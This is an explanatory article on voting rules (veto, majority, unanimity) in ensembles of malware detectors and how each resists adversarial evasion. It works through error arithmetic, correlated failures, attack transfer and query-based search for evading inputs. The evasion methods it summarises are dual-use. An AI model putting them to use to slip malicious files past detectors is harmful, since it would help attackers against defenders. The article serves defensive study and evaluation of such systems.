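# Majority and veto voting in classifier ensembles as defences against adversarial evasion

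## What are voting ensembles and evasion attacks?

A voting ensemble is a group of detectors, called members, that examine the same input and combine their verdicts by counting votes. In computer security the input may be a program file, an email or a packet of network traffic, and the aim is usually to detect whether it is malicious. Vendors had been selling file and email scanners built from several antivirus engines for some years when Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012), in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, studied 32 engines that the website VirusTotal runs on submitted files. In an evasion attack, somebody deliberately tries to get a malicious input past the members, and this is when the way votes are counted matters most.

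### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. *Waste not* (Marques, Rhode and Gashi, 2021) combined 37 neural networks that work this way. Each network receives measurements from a program running in a virtual machine, such as processor use and network traffic, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as malware. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless programs.

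The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that a detector flags. Papers also call it the true positive rate, sensitivity or recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and some papers report its complement, specificity. Neither rate depends on how common malicious inputs are. That quantity, the share of all inputs that are malicious, is the base rate, and it decides what the alarms are worth:

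| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless files | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The proportions come from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a catalogue of common research mistakes. The detection rate is 99% and the false-positive rate is 1%, but 100 of the 199 alarms are false because the base rate of malware is just under 1%. If malware were ten times rarer, the same detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every 99 real ones.

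Overlooking this arithmetic is the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned intrusion-detection researchers about it in 2000, but Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in the field still had false-positive rates of around one in a hundred. In the simulated company network built for Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), simple pattern-matching rules caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, far more than any team of analysts could work through. A voting rule that catches more attacks but also accumulates its members' false alarms can overwhelm analysts in the same way.

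### Changing an input that must still work

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that a trained detector lets it through, while the input still does its harm. It happens at test time, when the detector is already in use and the attacker controls only the input. For example, a spammer might reword a message until it gets past the filter. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Poisoning happens earlier, while the detector is learning, as when a spammer sends junk stuffed with words from ordinary mail so that a filter trained on it starts blocking ordinary mail. Defenders have tried voting ensembles against both attacks, but poisoning can corrupt the classifiers in the ensemble, whereas evasion leaves them unchanged.

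Much of the best-known work on evasion concerns images, which are easy to attack. A pixel can take any value from 0 to 255, and a person can still recognise a photograph after a little noise is added. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals can calculate which small changes affect its score most and apply them.

Programs break more easily, because a careless change to a few bytes can stop them from running. The attacker therefore needs edits that preserve the program's behaviour. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of such edits. One replaces an instruction with an equivalent, such as "add 16" with "subtract minus 16". The other moves a stretch of code to a new part of the file and puts a jump to it in the old location.

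A second obstacle is that many detectors classify a program using only a list of features computed from it, such as how often each byte value occurs. An attacker may work out a list of features that would pass and then find no way to build a program that has them. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, dismisses attacks that stop at the feature list as unrealistic because they alter the numbers without producing a working malicious program. Even an edit that keeps the program working tends to change features that the attacker meant to leave alone.

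Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, sorted the attacker's constraints into four groups:

- the edits the attacker is able to make automatically;
- the behaviour that those edits must preserve;
- plausibility, meaning that the result should look normal to a human who inspects it;
- robustness to preprocessing, since a defender may strip out unused code before the detector runs.

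These constraints do not stop attackers. The same researchers built an attack that works within them by transplanting pieces of harmless apps into malicious Android apps. It evaded a well-known detector called DREBIN, and a hardened version of it, and needed only minutes per app. Because of the constraints, though, an evasion figure can be trusted only if somebody checked that the altered files still worked. In the competition that *Against All Odds* (2020) describes, the organisers checked this and counted a file only if it behaved like the original malware.

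### What the attacker knows

How hard evasion is depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's design and its internal parameters. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to study the worst case.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about how the model works internally but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. Some systems return the model's score, so the attacker can see whether each edit helped a little. Others return only a yes or a no, so the attacker has to find the decision boundary by trial and error. This is slower, but NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure covers attacks in general, not specifically attacks on malware detectors. Gray-box attacks fall between black-box and white-box attacks.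 For example, the attacker may know the model's design and features but not its parameters.

An attacker who cannot query the target detector may still have a similar model, perhaps one trained on public data. The attacker makes an input that fools this substitute and hopes it also fools the target. An attack transfers when an input made to fool one detector also fools another.

Transfer matters to any ensemble because the extra members would add nothing if every file made to fool one member also fooled the others. Adversarial images transfer readily between models, but the evidence for malware is less settled. Salman and colleagues start from the premise that transfer largely fails for malware, while *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) cites earlier work in which malware altered to evade one model also evaded another. Both can be true, since attacks may transfer sometimes but not reliably,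 and the rate will depend on how similar the detectors are.

An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defence, including its voting rule. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) specifies that the attacker constructs the attack after the defence is completely specified and with full knowledge of it. Many tests of ensembles do not meet this standard. Researchers craft files against one member and count how many the ensemble still catches, which measures how well the attack transfers to the other members. An adaptive attacker would target as many members at once as needed to change the result of the vote.

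Many defences that withstand non-adaptive attacks fail against adaptive ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, calls evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Poor evaluation is also common in security research. Reviewers for *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half gave an at least partly inadequate account of the attacker.

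### The voting rules and their names

Nearly every vote in this field is a k-of-n rule: the ensemble raises an alarm when at least k of its n members do. Write v₁ for the first member's vote, 1 if it flags the input and 0 if it passes it, and so on for the rest. The ensemble then raises an alarm when

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ k.

The choice of k is the whole rule. Take a file on which three members return the verdicts malicious, harmless, harmless, so that the sum is 1:

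| Rule | Alarms needed (k) | Other names | Result for the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1 | OR, 1-out-of-n, minority rule, max voting | Alarm |
| Majority | More than half of n (here 2) | Simple or strict majority | Passes |
| Unanimity | n (here 3) | AND, n-out-of-n, consensus | Passes |

The same votes could make the veto right or wrong about this file, depending on whether the file is malware. If it is, one member detected it and the veto correctly flagged the file. If it is an ordinary program, that member made an error, which the veto turned into a false alarm.

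The names vary because several fields arrived at the same rules separately. Researchers who study sensor networks usually write OR and AND, as in the survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026). Marques and colleagues write 1-out-of-N and N-out-of-N, a notation common among engineers who study safety systems, and shorten "two out of three" to 2oo3. Salman and colleagues prefer minority, majority and consensus. *Against All Odds* uses "max voting" for a rule meant to make the attacker evade every model.

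A majority vote can tie when n is even. A strict majority of four members is three, but *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) sets k at n/2, so two alarms out of four are enough. *On Ensemble Learning* (Stamp, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) suggests breaking ties with a coin flip. Using an odd number of members avoids ties.

In malware research, as in Shahzad and Lavesson's *Veto-based Malware Detection*, a "veto" means that one member flagging a file overrides any number that would pass it. Of the voting rules' names, this one is the most likely to mislead, because a veto in politics stops something from happening. A newcomer could reasonably expect it to mean that a single "harmless" vote prevents the alarm, which is how the unanimity rule works. There are also modified versions, such as the trust-based veto in *Ensemble-based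 Malware Detection with Different Voting Schemes*, but "veto" without a qualifier means the plain 1-of-n rule.

### Votes and averaged scores

An ensemble can also combine its members' scores directly instead of voting, most simply by averaging them and applying one threshold to the result. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the votes malicious, harmless and harmless came from scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30, with a threshold of 0.5. A majority vote passes the file, but the average is 0.55, so averaging raises an alarm. The vote ignores how far each score is from the threshold, and here the first score is much further from it than the other two.

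Sensor researchers call votes "hard" decisions and scores "soft" ones. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* reports that soft decisions generally detect better, especially when signals are noisy, but require sending more data. That advantage may not hold under attack. Suppose three members each give a piece of malware a score of 0.70, and an attacker pushes one of those scores down to 0.05. The average falls to 0.48 and the file passes. A majority vote still catches it by two to one, because each member has only one vote, however far the attacker lowers its score.

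Taking the highest score is equivalent to a veto if all the members share one threshold, because the highest score crosses that threshold exactly when at least one member would have raised an alarm. This is presumably where the name "max voting" comes from.

### Why the members should differ

None of these rules helps much if the members all fail together. Members have correlated errors when they fail on the same inputs more often than independent members would. In a ten-input example from Stamp and colleagues, three classifiers with accuracies of 80%, 80% and 70% make nearly the same mistakes, so their majority vote reaches only 80%, no better than the best of them alone. Three weaker classifiers, with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, make different mistakes and reach 90% by majority vote. An attacker using transfer creates the same kind of overlap deliberately, by looking for one file on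 which many members fail at once.

Suppose the members do differ and an attacker has fooled one of three. If the alarm requires a unanimous vote, the attack succeeds. Under a majority rule, the other two members outvote the fooled one and raise the alarm. Under a veto rule, any one member can raise the alarm, so the attacker must fool all three. However, the veto rule also produces a false alarm when only one member wrongly flags a harmless file.

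## How do majority and veto rules combine the members' errors?

A voting rule combines the members' misses separately from their false alarms, so judging a rule means calculating its effect on malicious and harmless files separately. With no attacker present, the calculation requires only a little probability theory. The main difficulty is knowing how much the members' mistakes overlap.

### Majority votes among independent members

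Suppose that each of n members flags a file with probability p, independently of the others. Write C(n, j) for the number of ways to pick j members out of n. The chance that exactly j members flag the file is C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and a k-of-n rule raises an alarm whenever j is at least k. Adding up those cases gives the binomial formula:

P(alarm) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n.

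The formula gives the ensemble's detection rate when p is the members' detection rate, and its false-positive rate when p is their false-positive rate. For a majority of three, it simplifies to 3p² − 2p³. If three members each detect 80% of malware and flag 1% of harmless files, a majority vote reduces both kinds of error, detecting 89.6% of malware and flagging only about 0.03% of harmless files.

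The gain grows with the number of members, as Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2000), in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, calculated:

| Each member is right | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

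The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, in a theorem about juries. If jurors decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each is right less than half the time, a larger jury is less likely to be right, so a single juror does best.

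Condorcet's jurors are all equally good, which detectors are not. But the result survives unequal members, provided that none of them errs too often. A proof in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) takes the highest error rate among n independent members, e, and assumes that it is below one half. The majority's error rate is then at most

exp(−2((n + 1)/2 − ne)² / n).

If each of 21 members errs at most 20% of the time, this guarantees that the majority errs less than about 1.2% of the time, and with 101 such members, less than once in a hundred million.

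Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, applied the binomial formula to malware detectors. They concluded that a majority vote of 20 or more independent detectors is almost perfect if each misses less than 20% of malware. Twenty detectors that each miss exactly 20% would catch 99.9% of it, counting a tie as an alarm. If each misses 30%, about 50 are needed. If each misses half or more, a majority vote is useless however many detectors there are.

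They then analysed 9.4 million files that 47 antivirus engines had scanned on VirusTotal. Nobody had established which of the files were malicious, so they used the engines' votes to estimate how often each engine missed malware and how often it flagged harmless files. Eight engines appeared to miss more than half of the malware, and none had both error rates under 10%. Even so, they calculated that a majority vote of all 47 engines would label essentially every file correctly.

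That last figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the engines err independently. Two vendors had each supplied two engines, and Du and colleagues dropped one from each vendor because such pairs probably share technology, but that removes only the most obvious overlap. The second assumption is that a given engine is equally likely to miss any malicious file. They concede that this may be false, because some engines are better at some types of malware than at others. As a later example shows, this assumption can make a majority look far better than it is.

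Condorcet's condition also explains why a majority vote can be dangerous under attack. When independent members each miss more than half of the malware, a majority vote misses even more. Nine members that each detect 40% of malware detect only 26.7% by majority vote, and nine that each detect 30% detect 9.9%. An attack that cuts each member's detection rate from 80% to 30% while leaving the members independent would therefore cut the majority's rate from 98.0% to 9.9%.

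### The limits on a veto's false alarms

A veto is easier to analyse, because two limits on its false-positive rate hold whether or not the members' errors are independent. Let f₁, f₂, …, fₙ be the members' false-positive rates and F the ensemble's.

Under a veto, every harmless file that any member flags becomes a false alarm of the whole ensemble. F is therefore at least as high as the highest false-alarm rate among the members.

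For the upper limit, add up all the members' false alarms. Each false alarm of the ensemble came from at least one member, so it appears in the total at least once, and more than once if several members flagged the same file. The total is therefore at least as large as the ensemble's count. Together:

max(f₁, …, fₙ) ≤ F ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ.

F can reach both limits. It equals the highest member's rate if that member also flags every harmless file that any other member flags. It equals the sum of the members' rates if no two members flag the same harmless file.

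The lower limit means that no choice of other members can remove a noisy member's false alarms from a veto system. If one detector flags 3% of harmless files, the ensemble flags at least 3%, even if the other members never raise a false alarm. To get below 3%, the defender has to change the noisy detector (by raising its threshold, for example), drop it, or stop using the plain veto.

By the same argument, a veto detects at least as many malicious files as its best member does, again regardless of how the members' errors are correlated. This guarantee is the veto's main attraction, and a majority vote does not provide it.

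If the members are independent, the exact rate is easy to find. A harmless file passes only if every member passes it, so

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

When independent members have small false-positive rates, the veto's rate is close to their sum. A veto of ten independent members that each flag 1% of harmless files flags 9.6% of them. With 47 such members, it flags about 38%. The veto's rate never exceeds the sum, so a defender who wants a ten-member veto to stay under 0.1% can require each member to stay under 0.01%, without measuring how the members' errors overlap.

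### Three detectors and a million files

Suppose that three independent detectors have these rates:

- A detects 90% of malware and flags 0.1% of harmless files.
- B detects 85% and flags 0.5%.
- C detects 95% and flags 3%.

For the veto, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.97, or about 3.58%, which lies between the limits of 3% and 3.6%. A malicious file gets through only if all three detectors miss it, so the detection rate is 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.05, or about 99.9%.

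The majority rule raises an alarm when at least two of the three members do. If the members have unequal alarm rates a, b and c, the chance of this is ab + ac + bc − 2abc, where the last term corrects for counting the three-alarm case three times. This gives a false-positive rate of about 0.018% and a detection rate of 97.4%.

These percentages become more telling with a base rate. Among a million files, let 1,000 be malicious:

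| | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| B alone | 850 | 4,995 | 15% |
| C alone | 950 | 29,970 | 3.1% |
| Veto | 999 | about 35,800 | 2.7% |
| Majority | 974 | about 185 | 84% |
| Unanimity | 727 | fewer than 1 | over 99.9% |

The majority vote catches more malware and raises fewer false alarms than any single detector. The veto catches 25 more malicious files than the majority but raises about 35,600 more false alarms, or roughly 1,400 for each extra detection. That could be a good trade if a missed file is catastrophic and false alarms are easy to check, but it is probably a very bad one if a person has to investigate each alarm.

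Most of the veto's false alarms come from C. Dropping C would lose 14 detections and remove five-sixths of the false alarms, leaving a veto of A and B that catches 985 malicious files and raises about 6,000 false alarms. If A and B made no errors, a veto that included C would catch all 1,000 malicious files but still raise C's 29,970 false alarms, so only 3.2% of its alarms would be correct.

The last column of the table follows from Bayes' theorem. Write π for the base rate, D for the ensemble's detection rate and F for its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

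πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When malicious inputs are rare, π is tiny and 1 − π is almost 1, so F affects the result far more than D. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated this with a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the detection rate drops from 100% to 70%, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. If the false-positive rate instead rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

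Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would have stopped trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false.

At Axelsson's base rate, fewer than one in ten alarms from the majority vote of A, B and C would be real, compared with about one in 1,800 from the veto. A voting rule that works well on a test set in which half the files are malicious may therefore be unusable on a real network.

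### When the members err together

Everything so far about the majority's accuracy has assumed independence. To see how much depends on this, take three detectors that each flag 100 out of 1,000 harmless files, and change only which files they flag:

| How the false alarms overlap | Veto | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two members flag the same file | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Members are independent | 271 | 28 | 1 |
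| Every flagged file has exactly two alarms | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| All three flag the same files | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the third row, the majority vote raises more false alarms than any of its members. Each pair of detectors shares 50 false alarms that the remaining detector does not raise, so each detector has 100 false alarms and the ensemble has 150.

It cannot get worse than this, and a short counting argument shows why. Each false alarm of a k-of-n ensemble requires false alarms from at least k members. The three detectors have 300 between them, and a majority needs two at a time, so it can raise at most 150. In general,

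F ≤ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / k.

With k = 1, this is again the veto's upper limit. For a majority vote of three members with equal error rates, it is 1.5 times the error rate of one member. In *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, Bax (2021) showed that for an odd number m of members with an average error rate p, the majority's error rate can reach 2p(1 − 1/(m + 1)), which approaches twice the average as the ensemble grows. In the worst case, whenever any members are wrong, just enough of them are wrong together to win by a single vote.

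Unequal members can have a tighter limit. In the example of A, B and C, any two alarms must include one from A or B. The majority's false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed 0.1% + 0.5% = 0.6%, however many false alarms C raises. This is a real advantage over the veto, in which C's false alarms all get through. But 0.6% is still about 32 times the rate that independence predicted. Similar counting gives the full range for both rules:

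| | If independent | Possible range with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, false-positive rate | 3.58% | 3% to 3.6% |
| Veto, detection rate | 99.9% | 95% to 100% |
| Majority, false-positive rate | 0.018% | 0% to 0.6% |
| Majority, detection rate | 97.4% | 85% to 100% |

Correlation barely changes this veto's false alarms, because C raises most of them in any case. It can harm the majority vote much more. At the top of its false-alarm range, the majority would raise about 6,000 false alarms per million files instead of 185. At the bottom of its detection range, it would catch no more than B, the weakest detector of the three.

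Dependence between members can also help. Kuncheva and colleagues listed all 28 ways in which three classifiers could each be right on six out of ten objects. The accuracy of the majority vote ranges from 40% to 90% across these arrangements, compared with 64.8% for independent members. It is highest when the 18 correct votes fall two each on nine objects, and lowest when the 12 wrong votes fall two each on six objects. The vote is more accurate than it would be with independent members in twelve arrangements, matches a single classifier's 60% in eleven, and is worse than a single classifier in five. These counts don't show how likely each outcome is, since nobody knows which arrangements real classifiers tend to produce.

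A defender cannot predict the majority's accuracy just from how often each pair of members fails together. In one arrangement from the same list, every pair of classifiers is right together on four objects and wrong together on two, and the majority scores 80%. In another, every pair has the same overlap, but the majority scores 40%. The arrangements differ in how often all three classifiers are right or wrong together, which pairwise figures don't capture.

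The same group's later paper, *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (2003), found that the largest improvement comes when all pairs of members have the same negative dependence, meaning that each tends to be right where the other is wrong. In *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) judged negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems and their benefits usually unattainable, so positive correlation is the more realistic concern.

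### Hard files and the limits of adding members

Members' errors can be positively correlated simply because some files are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 90% of malicious files are easy and each member detects 95% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each member detects only 30%. Suppose also that the members err independently within each group. Each member then detects 88.5% of malicious files overall.

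A majority of nine detects 91.0%, well below the 99.8% expected from that average if the members' errors were independent. The nine members catch nearly every easy file, but they are usually wrong on the hard files, so the vote is wrong on those even more often than a single member and catches fewer than a tenth of them. A majority of three does slightly better, at 91.5%. Adding members beyond nine lowers the rate towards 90%, because the ensemble ends up missing every hard file. Bax proved more generally that, when members are picked at random from a larger pool, picking more of them helps on inputs that fewer than half of the pool get wrong and hurts on inputs that more than half get wrong.

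By contrast, a veto with nine members catches 96% of the hard files and 99.6% of all the malware in the same set, because one alarm is enough. The best argument for a veto when nobody is attacking is that it can catch files that most members miss. However, it still accumulates false alarms, and it depends on the members missing different hard files.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, turned the idea of shared difficulty into a formula. In their model, each member's score for an input is partly a component that all members share and partly noise of its own. Adding members averages out the noise but leaves the shared component untouched. If each member is right with probability p, which must be above one half, and the scores have correlation ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

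Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any positive correlation this is above zero. With members that are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14% and stays there, however many members join. At a correlation close to 1, every k-of-n rule behaves like a single member.

The value of 0.6 is close to what Li and Hai measured for language models rather than malware detectors. They had 28 models judge whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct, and collected 174,384 votes. Among the models that anyone can download, pairs from different families had average correlations of about 0.58 to 0.60. Repeated votes from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so they added almost nothing.

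*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If the same is true of security detectors, a defender who picks the most accurate members may also pick the ones most likely to fail together.

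In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A veto would not necessarily have scored 98.4%, because it lets one member overrule the others only when that member answers "malicious", and it does so even when that answer is wrong.

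Correlation also affects which threshold k is best, though it may matter less than the relative seriousness of false acceptances and false rejections. Li and Hai compared rules by their average loss, which counted both kinds of error and weighted each by its seriousness. A plain majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing k to suit the weights, while assuming that the models were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and taking the measured correlations into account reduced it to 50.77. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from choosing k to suit the weights instead of defaulting to a majority.

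Majority votes may not backfire often. In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) identified a condition under which a majority vote's error rate never exceeds its members' average. Roughly, inputs on which slightly fewer than half of the members err must be at least as common as inputs on which slightly more than half do. The condition held in all their tests, which used standard image, text and medical data, among others. They also showed that, under this condition, the relative reduction in error cannot exceed the members' disagreement rate divided by their average error rate, so voting helps little when members rarely disagree.

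Those tests involved no attacker, however. The condition holds only if files on which just over half of the members are wrong are rare, and an attacker trying to evade detection deliberately produces such files.

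## How many members must an attacker fool, and can a vote guarantee detection?

An attacker does not have to fool every member of an ensemble, only enough of them to bring the number of alarms below k. If m members flag a malicious file as it stands, the attacker has to silence

m − k + 1

of them, which leaves k − 1 alarms. For an ensemble of three:

| Members that flag the file | Veto (k = 1) | Majority (k = 2) | Unanimity (k = 3) |
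|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Silence 3 | Silence 2 | Silence 1 |
| 2 | Silence 2 | Silence 1 | Already passes |
| 1 | Silence 1 | Already passes | Already passes |

The number m depends on the file. If only one member of a ten-member veto ensemble detects a particular piece of malware, the attacker has to fool just that member. Adding a member makes evasion harder only for the files that member detects.

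Some attackers instead want a harmless file flagged, perhaps to get a rival's program quarantined or to bury analysts in alarms before a real attack. If m members already flag the file, the attacker needs k − m more alarms. With three members and none flagging the file yet, that is one alarm under a veto, two under a majority vote and three under unanimity. A veto is the easiest rule to abuse because the attacker has to fool only one member and can choose the easiest one.

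No choice of k protects against both attackers. If all n members flag the malicious file and none flags the harmless one, an attacker must change n − k + 1 votes to hide the malware or k votes to frame the harmless file. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so changing k to make one attack harder makes the other easier.

### How transfer decides the gain

How much harder a voting rule makes evasion depends on how often attacks transfer between its members.

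Suppose an attacker alters malicious files, and each of three members misses an altered file with probability 0.4. If the members fail independently, the file gets past a veto only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. It gets past a majority vote when at least two miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35.2%. If the members always fail together, the ensemble behaves like a single member, and every rule lets 40% of the files through.

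| How the members' failures overlap | Veto | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.4% | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| Members fail together on half the files, independently on the rest | 23.2% | 37.6% | 59.2% |
| Always together | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The veto depends more than the majority on its members missing files independently. Even when they don't, it catches at least as many files as its best member. A majority can do worse than its members, missing up to 60% of the files here if the attacker fools exactly two of the three members at a time.

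An attacker who has a copy of one member can do better than these averages. If the attacker builds a file that is certain to fool member A, and it also fools B and C with probability t each, independently, then it passes a veto with probability t². It passes a majority vote with probability 1 − (1 − t)², because the attacker now needs to fool only one of the other two. These probabilities are 16% and 64% if t is 40%, and 1% and 19% if t is 10%. The value of t for real malware detectors has to be measured experimentally.

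Attackers can also try again. If each attempt is independent of the others and succeeds at the table's rates for independent members, an attacker needs on average 2.5 attempts to get past one member, 2.8 to get past the majority and almost 16 to get past the veto. A program that generates variants automatically can easily make sixteen attempts if the attacker can see the verdicts, but this becomes much harder if each failure alerts the defender.

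### Searching for a file that passes

The calculations so far treat evasion as random. A capable attacker instead searches for inputs that evade detection, and the voting rule changes the shape of the region they search.

The clearest case is a veto over linear detectors. A linear detector multiplies each feature of a file by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. If the features are treated as the coordinates of a point, the detector's boundary is flat, with the files it passes on one side and the files it flags on the other. Under a veto, a file passes only if every detector passes it. The region of such files is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. At any point on that line, each detector's total is no higher than the larger of its totals at the two ends, so it stays below the threshold.

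Under unanimity, the flagged region is convex instead, by the same argument. Under a majority, neither region has to be convex. Suppose that files have two features, x and y, and that A raises an alarm if x ≥ 0, B if y ≥ 0 and C if x + y ≤ 1. The points (−1, −1) and (3, −1) each get one alarm and pass, but (1, −1), halfway between them, gets alarms from A and C. The majority also flags (−5, 0) and (0, −5) but passes the point halfway between them.

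An attacker who knows the whole system can find the smallest change that gets past a veto of linear members by solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard software does quickly even with thousands of features. Against a majority vote, the attacker must also choose which members to fool. With three members, there are three pairs to try, each of them another convex problem. With 47 members that all flag the file, there are about 16 trillion ways to choose the 24 that the attacker must fool.

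Perdomo and Singer (2019) met a similar obstacle in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, where they treated such attacks as a game between an attacker and a defender with several classifiers. Finding the optimal attack on many linear classifiers is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of classifiers grows. Perdomo and Singer used a convex approximation instead, and their attacks worked well on image classifiers. The hardness protects the defender only from an attacker who insists on the smallest possible change, and most attackers can settle for any change that works.

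Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, showed that an attacker who sees only the verdicts can evade a single linear classifier with close to the smallest possible change to the input, using a manageable number of queries. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended this to every classifier whose passing region or flagged region is convex, which includes veto and unanimity rules over linear members.

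Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses and may submit any combination of feature values. The attacker begins with the file that they would ideally send, which the classifier flags, and with one other file that passes. The cost of a change is

c₁|x₁ − a₁| + c₂|x₂ − a₂| + … + c_D|x_D − a_D|,

where a is the ideal file, x is the altered one, D is the number of features and each c is the price of changing one feature by one unit. The aim is a passing file whose cost is at most a small fraction, ε, above the minimum.

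When the flagged region is convex, as under unanimity, the attacker can search by picking a cost and changing one feature at a time as far as that cost allows, first up and then down, which takes 2D queries for D features. If the classifier flags all of these changes, convexity implies that it also flags every mixture of them, so no file at that cost can pass. The attacker then tries a higher cost, or a lower one if any change passed. With 1,000 features, a tolerance of 10% and starting limits on the cost that differ by a factor of 1,024, the search takes at most seven rounds, or 14,000 queries. A refined version needs fewer, though no method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000. The search also shows that unanimity is a weak defence, since a lowest-cost evasion can consist of changing one feature because the attacker needs to fool only one linear member.

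A veto is harder for the attacker because the smallest change that evades it may involve many features. Nelson and colleagues adapted a method that takes a random walk through the passing region and repeatedly cuts away parts that cannot contain a file needing less change. The number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. Theorists call this efficient because the growth is not exponential, but it suggests about 10¹⁵ queries for 1,000 features. This figure is one method's worst case and does not prove that a veto resists better searches. An attacker also does not always need a near-minimal change, and in this model they start with a file that already passes.

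The results also depend on how the attacker measures the size of a change to the input. With ordinary straight-line distance, finding a near-minimal evasion can require exponentially many queries, even when a unanimity rule's flagged region is convex.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved a broader result in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. If a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from labelled examples, an attacker can efficiently copy it. In the proof, the attacker collects inputs, labels them with the classifier's verdicts and runs the same kind of learning algorithm. The attacker can then plan the evasion offline against the copy.

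This does not settle the question for a vote. A defender usually trains the members separately, and the combined rule may not be learnable from its verdicts alone even if each member is learnable. The copy is also guaranteed to be accurate only on average over ordinary inputs, but the attacker will use it on unusual ones.

### Giving members different features

Defenders often hear that the members should use different features, as in the ensembles that Biggio, Fumera and Roli studied for security tasks in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*. A change made to fool one member should then leave the others unaffected. This is a good reason to expect an evasion to require more changes, but separate features can also make the evasion easier for the attacker to find.

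Suppose an attacker needs 2, 3 and 7 units of change to fool members A, B and C respectively. If the members share no features, the attacker must fool each one separately, so evasion takes 12 units under a veto, 5 under a majority vote (fooling A and B) and 2 under unanimity (fooling only A). If the members share features, one set of changes might fool all three with as little as 7 units. Fooling all three might also take more than 12, since a change that lowers one member's score can raise another's.

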